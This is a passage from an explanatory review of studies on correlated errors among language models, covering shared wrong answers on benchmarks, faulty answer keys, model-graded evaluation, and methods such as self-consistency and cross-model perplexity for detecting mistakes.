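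A benchmark of Colombian law gave similar results. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but the paper doesn't report how often this would happen by chance. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model and 75% for the average one. If 15 models with the same average accuracy made errors independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

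Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key, weaker models looked more accurate than they were, because the judge accepted any mistake it also made. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

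### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems without answer options. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted, an all-wrong rate of 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%, so the observed rate was about 2.5 times as high. This ratio is uncertain because the count is small, and Chen gives a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. As shown earlier, pairwise correlations can't determine the all-wrong rate, and here they apparently gave much too low an estimate.

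The format of the questions also affects how often every model fails. Chen gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at least one model got each question right. Chen then asked the questions again without the answer options. On the 79 questions with complete results, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and every model failed on 10 questions (12.7%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 22%).

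Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models guessed independently at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong would be about one in three million. A multiple-choice exam can therefore hide a gap in knowledge that every model shares.

However, the models may have given different wrong answers, so the 12.7% is not a false-agreement rate. A panel of five language models graded these free responses, and the graders could have shared some mistakes.

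### When the answer key is wrong

All of these studies count an answer as wrong if it differs from the answer key or the human label. If the key or label is wrong, models that give the right answer will seem to make the same mistake. This distorts the results most for accurate models, because they make few real errors.

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions on a four-option exam. Suppose also that two models make independent errors and that each wrong option is equally likely. The table shows how similar the models would appear.

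| Real error rate of each model | Same answer when the key marks both wrong | Goel and colleagues' similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.35 |

Faulty answer keys alone could therefore make errors seem more correlated as models improve, even if the real errors are independent. But they hardly affect the results for inaccurate models, so they can't explain why the errors of almost every pair that Kim and colleagues tested matched more often than chance would predict.

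Answer keys do contain errors of this kind. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged 874 questions where stronger models were less likely to match the key. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the other questions. One key, for example, lists as correct an answer claiming that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Some errors came from older benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which supplied the Hugging Face questions and some of the questions Goel and colleagues used.

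The 81% may be too high, because GPT-5.4 labelled answer keys as wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. If those models shared a misconception, GPT-5.4 could have labelled a correct key as wrong.

Errors in a test's answer key can also hide shared mistakes, because models that give the same wrong answer as the key are marked correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports wrong labels in ten standard test sets. On the mislabelled examples, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often.

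Chen's 17 problems should be interpreted with particular care because strict answer matching may have rejected some correct answers. Chen calls MATH-500 saturated, meaning that the best models have nearly mastered it, but the best of the 67 models tested scored only 83.6%. An earlier version of Chen's grading program misread long answers, which changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, although Chen fixed this fault and regraded everything. Reading the 17 problems and the models' answers could settle whether any correct answers were rejected.

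Manrique and colleagues inspected their ten hardest questions. All 15 models missed the same five. One of these depended on a document that the prompt didn't include, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested legal doctrine. On the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a more specific option. Another of the ten questions had a contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)".

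Kohli's labels have a different problem, because they record the majority opinion of annotators who often disagreed. A model that gives a reasonable minority answer is marked wrong, and if all nine models give it, that counts as nine errors. Kohli repeated the analysis on the 179 pairs of sentences where at least 80% of annotators agreed. The panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.30, compared with 0.39 for all the pairs. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and each question has a fixed label, the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Those labels may also contain errors, since RewardBench was one of the benchmarks that Land and Bikel examined.

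Contested labels seem to explain some of the overlap between Kohli's judges, but not most of it. The objection is stronger against the reported finding that overlap rises with accuracy. To test it directly, researchers would have to correct the answer keys and recalculate the correlations.

### Difficult questions and tempting options

The difficulty function shows that models with no connection between them can share real errors if some questions are harder than others. They can also choose the same wrong answer because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose two models independently choose one wrong option 80% of the time when they are wrong, and each of the other two 10% of the time. When both are wrong, their answers will match 66% of the time, slightly more often than Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

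Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards using a baseline that included an estimate of how hard each answer option was for models to judge correctly. A tempting wrong option therefore counted as difficult. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so a question can be rated as difficult when the models share a mistake for some other reason. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed almost uncorrelated, because the analysis treated any question they all got wrong as difficult. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. If all current models share a blind spot, this method could misclassify the affected questions as hard. Jo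 and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of shared errors.

To test whether the judges make the same errors because some sentence pairs are hard for people, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which the annotators disagreed to a similar extent. This lowered the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06, so human disagreement accounts for little of the overlap. Some pairs may still be hard for models for reasons that don't affect people.

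The best remedy depends on why the models' errors overlap, because replacing one model with another won't help much if the same questions are hard for both.

### Common ancestry and training data

Some models probably share errors because one is based on the other or both share a base model. On HELM, two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on 99.87% of such questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between them. Unrelated models seem unlikely to match so closely.

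For most models, though, coming from different families makes only a modest difference. The table shows average error correlations. Gorbett and colleagues' figures come from two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true.

| Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
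| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60.

Lower correlation didn't reliably reduce false agreement either. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with the first probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With the second probe, the share was 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Measuring how many errors a checker shares with the model it will check is therefore much more useful than choosing a checker by the company that made it.

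Even models from separate families may have learned from much of the same text, including the same misconceptions. Developers also train models on other models' outputs, a practice called distillation, which could pass on those models' mistakes. Both explanations are plausible, but these studies compare finished models without varying their training data, so they can't show how much either contributes.

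Some evidence suggests that tempting options are only part of the reason for the overlap. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how often two wrong answers would match by chance. They measured how similarly the two models wrote by compressing their responses to 100 unrelated prompts, since texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. They adjusted the result for the texts' length and mix of characters.

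Models that wrote more similarly shared more wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 between difference in writing and shared errors. Tieman and Markou suspect that training data, architectures and development methods have converged, possibly in part because of distillation.

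In an exploratory check, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong GPQA options more often than expected from a baseline that kept each model's preferences among the options. The result held only for the two smaller model sizes. Bias toward particular answer letters doesn't generally seem to be a major cause of shared wrong answers. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found such a bias across 24 models, but the result depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

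Similarity between models' writing can be measured without an answer key, which makes it useful for choosing models for an ensemble. Tieman and Markou used it to choose groups of five models that wrote differently from one another, and compared them with other groups of similar accuracy. Majority votes were wrong on 11.4% of questions in the varied groups and 12.7% in the others, a reduction of about a tenth.

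## Can one language model's disagreement flag another's mistakes?

Choosing models that write differently made a majority vote slightly more accurate. Someone who relies on a single language model needs to know which of its answers to check. They can compare an answer with more samples from the same model, with the output of a slightly altered copy, or with a second model's answer. Each comparison can reveal a mistake only if the mistake depends on what changed. Repeated sampling changes the random choice of words, altering a copy changes the weights or the prompt a little, and using a second model changes the whole training process.

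### Repeated samples

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random according to the probabilities it computes. Asking the same question again can therefore produce a different answer. When a question is asked many times, self-consistency is the share of answers that match the most common one. A model that lacks the answer should spread its probability over several guesses, so low self-consistency can be a sign of a mistake.

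When a model is confidently wrong, its own samples often agree. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 97% of the time. Ten samples will all contain that answer 74% of the time, as often as they would all be right if the model gave the right answer 97% of the time. Taking more samples doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the model's probabilities, which are wrong in this case.

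Ding measured how common such mistakes are with 53 participants from a graduate course, who each sampled models 50 times per question. On GPQA questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples matched in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all results, so high self-consistency made an error only slightly less likely. About 70% of the wrong majority answers had at least 80% agreement.

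Rewording the prompt often didn't expose GPT-4.1's mistakes. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question (two or three per question on average), even though they had written their own prompts. Some of these questions probably have faulty answer keys, and GPT-4.1 is an older model. But a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.7 gave a similar result. At least 80% of its samples matched on 88% of the 48 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 36% of those.

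Self-consistency was still positively related to accuracy in all twelve of Ding's main comparisons. It was also useful for deciding when to stop sampling, since stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples without increasing the error rate.

A more sophisticated formula is unlikely to detect errors much better from the same samples. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on labelled examples to detect errors from how strongly each sampled answer implied each of the others. The network's performance approximates the best that any formula based on those comparisons could achieve, and the best existing formulas were already close to it.

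### Altered copies of one model

People who run small models on their own computers often use quantized copies, which save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested whether disagreement between two such copies of one model reveals errors. An 8-bit copy answered 8,398 multiple-choice questions, and a 6-bit copy then processed them. The best score was the total probability that the 6-bit copy gave to the options other than the 8-bit copy's answer. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on a held-out half of the questions.

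| Score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Doubt of the 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Doubt of the 8-bit copy after reordering the options | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The second copy added almost nothing because it was unsure about the same questions. In the smaller model, its score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the first copy's entropy, which is available without a second copy. Adding random noise to the weights was about as informative as quantizing them. A slightly altered copy repeats the original's mistakes. Stronger alterations mostly just produced a worse model: a 3-bit copy changed 74% of the answers, and the score's AUROC fell to 0.47.

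Moving every option one place along and running the 8-bit copy again was more useful. Among the third of answers in which the smaller model was most confident, 29.5% were wrong, and this method detected them with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.673 for entropy. It works because some answers depend on an option's position. Ding found this in larger models too, including GPT-4.1, whose majority answer kept the same content under every ordering on only 56% of 48 questions. But reordering can't detect an error that doesn't depend on position, and it only works on multiple-choice questions.

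### A second model's probabilities

Suppose a model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A second model that has learned the correct year, 1941, will give "1942" a low probability, however confident the first model was. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turn this into a score called cross-model perplexity:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p₂(token t))

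The answer has T tokens, and p₂ is the probability the second model assigns to each one, given the question and the earlier tokens. If an answer has two tokens and the second model assigns each a probability of 50%, the score is 2. If it assigns 50% to one and 2% to the other, the score is 10. The second model processes the finished answer once, which takes less computation than writing its own.

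Gorbett and Jana tested pairs from seven models of up to about 8 billion parameters each. The second model in each pair was always at least as accurate as the first. On MMLU exam questions, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy, and it did better in 12 of 15 pairs. In one pair, the score averaged about nine times higher when only the first model was wrong than in the other cases. The score therefore mainly detects errors that the second model doesn't share.

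On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the first model's own entropy did better than cross-model perplexity, both with a passage to consult (0.73 against 0.66) and without one (0.78 against 0.75). One reason is that a correct answer can have several wordings, and cross-model perplexity penalises any wording to which the second model assigns a low probability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cross-model perplexity led by only 0.62 to 0.58. The second model processes the first one's working before it reaches the result, so it may assign a high probability to a wrong number that follows from an earlier mistake.

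The score was also unreliable for some pairs of models with similar accuracy. When OLMo checked the equally accurate Mistral on MMLU, the AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.72 for Mistral's own entropy. When Qwen, which was only one percentage point more accurate, checked Mistral on TriviaQA with passages, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance.

The next table compares cross-model perplexity with methods that need more computation. It includes only pairs in which the second model was more accurate than the first by over five percentage points. Semantic entropy takes ten samples from the first model, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups.

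| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model gives a different answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

The best method on three of the four tests was to have the second model write its own answer and compare it with the first model's. This method scored so high on GSM8K partly because one of the checkers, Qwen2.5-7B, got 90% of the problems right, so comparing answers with it was almost like using an answer key. Asking the second model whether the first one's answer was correct worked much worse, with an AUROC of 0.52 on MMLU and 0.60 on GSM8K.

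### Comparing answers by meaning

Two longer answers can have the same meaning in different words, so Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare answers with an automatic measure of similarity. They use three quantities:

- own inconsistency = 1 − average similarity among one model's answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between that model's answers and those of a group of models
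- excess disagreement = total uncertainty − own inconsistency

If a model always gives the same answer and all the other models give a very different one, its own inconsistency is 0 and its excess disagreement is close to 1. Excess disagreement can therefore flag confident mistakes that repeatedly sampling the model would miss.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To keep the number of samples equal, they took either ten answers from one model or two from each of the five. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than a model's own inconsistency on every task, by as much as 0.15. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

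Excess disagreement separated right answers from wrong ones best where a model was most consistent with itself. On seven of the ten tasks, excess disagreement on its own was worse than the model's own inconsistency for choosing which answers to withhold. Excess disagreement subtracts that inconsistency, which is a useful warning. It was also a poor guide for summaries, since models can write different summaries that are all good.

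These results conflict with a money-saving rule proposed by Xue and colleagues. They found that a second model improved the best achievable detection even when it was weaker than the first, but their system consults it only when self-consistency is in a middle range, accepting answers above that range and rejecting those below it. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that this accepts confident mistakes. With GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the rule could have accepted most of the errors unchecked. It makes more sense for a model whose consistent answers are nearly always right, which a developer can test on a labelled sample.

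### When both systems agree on a mistake

McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, found that 57.2% of a system's errors occurred when its two "agents" agreed. The agents sorted 82,332 records of network traffic into four levels of severity. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees, and the other is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the five most similar training examples. The paper relates the finding to language models, although neither agent is one.

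The two algorithms are very different, but they learned from the same data and the same 30 features. Both were wrong on the same 13.4% of records, about 3.5 times as many as independent errors would produce. When the two agreed, they were wrong about 14% of the time, based on the published counts, compared with 19% for the random forest alone, so agreement made an answer only modestly more reliable.

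The paper also reports that 90.6% of the dangerous errors, in which the system underestimated the severity, occurred when the models agreed. That figure is high partly because the system resolved every disagreement by choosing the more severe level, which prevented most of the dangerous errors that would have occurred when they disagreed.

The overlap depended on the data as well as the algorithms. On hospital records of diabetes patients, 39% of errors occurred when the classifiers agreed. McDonnell and colleagues then replaced the nearest-neighbour classifier with a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary. This lowered the error correlation on the network data from 0.61 to 0.52 and reduced dangerous errors. On the hospital data, it raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.70 and increased dangerous errors by 3.1 percentage points.

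McDonnell and colleagues argue that as classifiers improve, a larger share of their errors occurs when they agree. The evidence for this is thin. They tried only two versions of a random forest on each dataset, and the stronger version raised that share from 55.5% to 57.2% on the network data and by only 0.3 percentage points on the hospital data.

### Estimating hidden errors without labels

A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for human observers can estimate models' error rates from their answers alone. Like the vote-weighting method described earlier, it alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating how reliable each model is.

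The method assumes that the models' errors are independent given the truth. Among false claims, learning that one model accepted a claim must not change the chance that another did, and the same must hold for rejections of true claims. Accurate models would then almost never accept the same false claim, so the method treats their agreement as strong evidence that the claim is true. Suppose three models share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 10% of claims, and they make no other errors. They always agree, so the method estimates that they are never wrong. The assumption also fails without a shared misconception if some claims are harder than others for every model.

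Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 language models. Two models can't share more errors than the better one makes, so the lower of their estimated error rates should be an upper limit on false agreement. For claims about whether film reviews were positive, false agreement between the models' text answers exceeded this limit in 51 of 78 pairs, compared with 81 of 301 pairs on three other datasets.

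Their own method, the lower bound described earlier, avoids the assumption. This "consistency floor" is the share of pairs of opposite claims in which both models accept both claims. In the earlier example of 100 pairs with 10 false agreements, it certified 6. It missed the other 4 because the false claim was the only one that both models accepted.

The same data give an upper limit, but it is rarely useful. Suppose that in another 70 pairs, the true claim is the only one that both models accept. The observer then sees 74 pairs with exactly one claim that both models accept, and can't tell the 4 mistakes from the 70 correct judgements. If all 74 were mistakes, false agreement would be 80%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no one can narrow this range of 6% to 80% without labels or further assumptions.

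For text answers, the floor detected 71% to 98% of false agreements across the four datasets, but many of the models tended to answer "yes" to everything. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to remove this bias, the share fell to between 30% and 78%.

They also applied the floor to probes, simple classifiers that judge claims from a model's internal activity. One type of probe, trained on both claims in each pair, rarely gave contradictory answers. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the floor detected only 5% of this probe's false agreements. Training a checker to be consistent can therefore hide shared errors without removing them.

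The floor is also valid only if the claims in each pair really are opposites. If both claims are true, two models that accept both are right, but the method counts this as a shared error.

### Ranking the claims that both models accept

The consistency floor doesn't identify which of the other agreed claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on examples of correct and false agreement. It uses both models' internal activity to rank the claims they both accept by how likely they are to be false. On new claims from the same dataset, its mean AUROC was 0.82. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the claims in its top-ranked tenth were false agreements, compared with 5% to 18% of randomly selected claims.

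On datasets outside its training data, the detector's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.66, depending on the type of probe. With one type, the detector did worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests. This is a serious limitation, because anyone with enough labelled examples from the new source to train another detector could also use them to check the models directly.

The detector did no better with both models' activity than with the more informative model's alone, so it doesn't seem to have found any special sign of shared error. Gorbett and colleagues were better able to find shared mistakes by ranking the same claims with probes trained only to distinguish true claims from false ones. These probes scored 0.90 on familiar data.

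### A more accurate checker or a more different one

False agreement depends on both the models' error rates and the correlation between their errors, and Gorbett and colleagues measured the two contributions separately. Replacing text answers with probes lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, mainly because the probes made fewer errors. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the extra overlap from correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

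Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly reduced false agreement, as the previous section described. The correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, so even a large relative reduction in it removes few of them.

Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of questions with two possible answers, and someone can choose among four checkers. An error is missed when both the model and the checker are wrong, and a false alarm occurs when only the checker is wrong.

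| Checker | Checker's error rate | ρ | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| More different | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| More accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| More accurate, but shares all its errors | 10% | 0.67 | 10.0% | 0% |

Halving the checker's error rate prevents about twice as many missed errors as lowering the correlation to 0.26, and it also removes most of the false alarms. With its original error rate, the checker would need a correlation of about 0.15 to miss as few errors. But the last row shows that a more accurate checker doesn't help if its remaining errors are ones the first model also makes. This is a risk because Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more accurate models' wrong answers tend to match more often.

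If the checker is more accurate than the model it checks, one could use the checker's answers instead, but this is usually avoided because of the cost. Gorbett and Jana used cross-model perplexity to decide which questions to pass from a weaker model to a stronger one, so the stronger model wrote answers only to those. Averaged over every possible share of questions passed on, this recovered 80% of the accuracy gap between the models on MMLU, compared with 55% when they used the weaker model's own entropy. Choosing questions at random would recover 50%.
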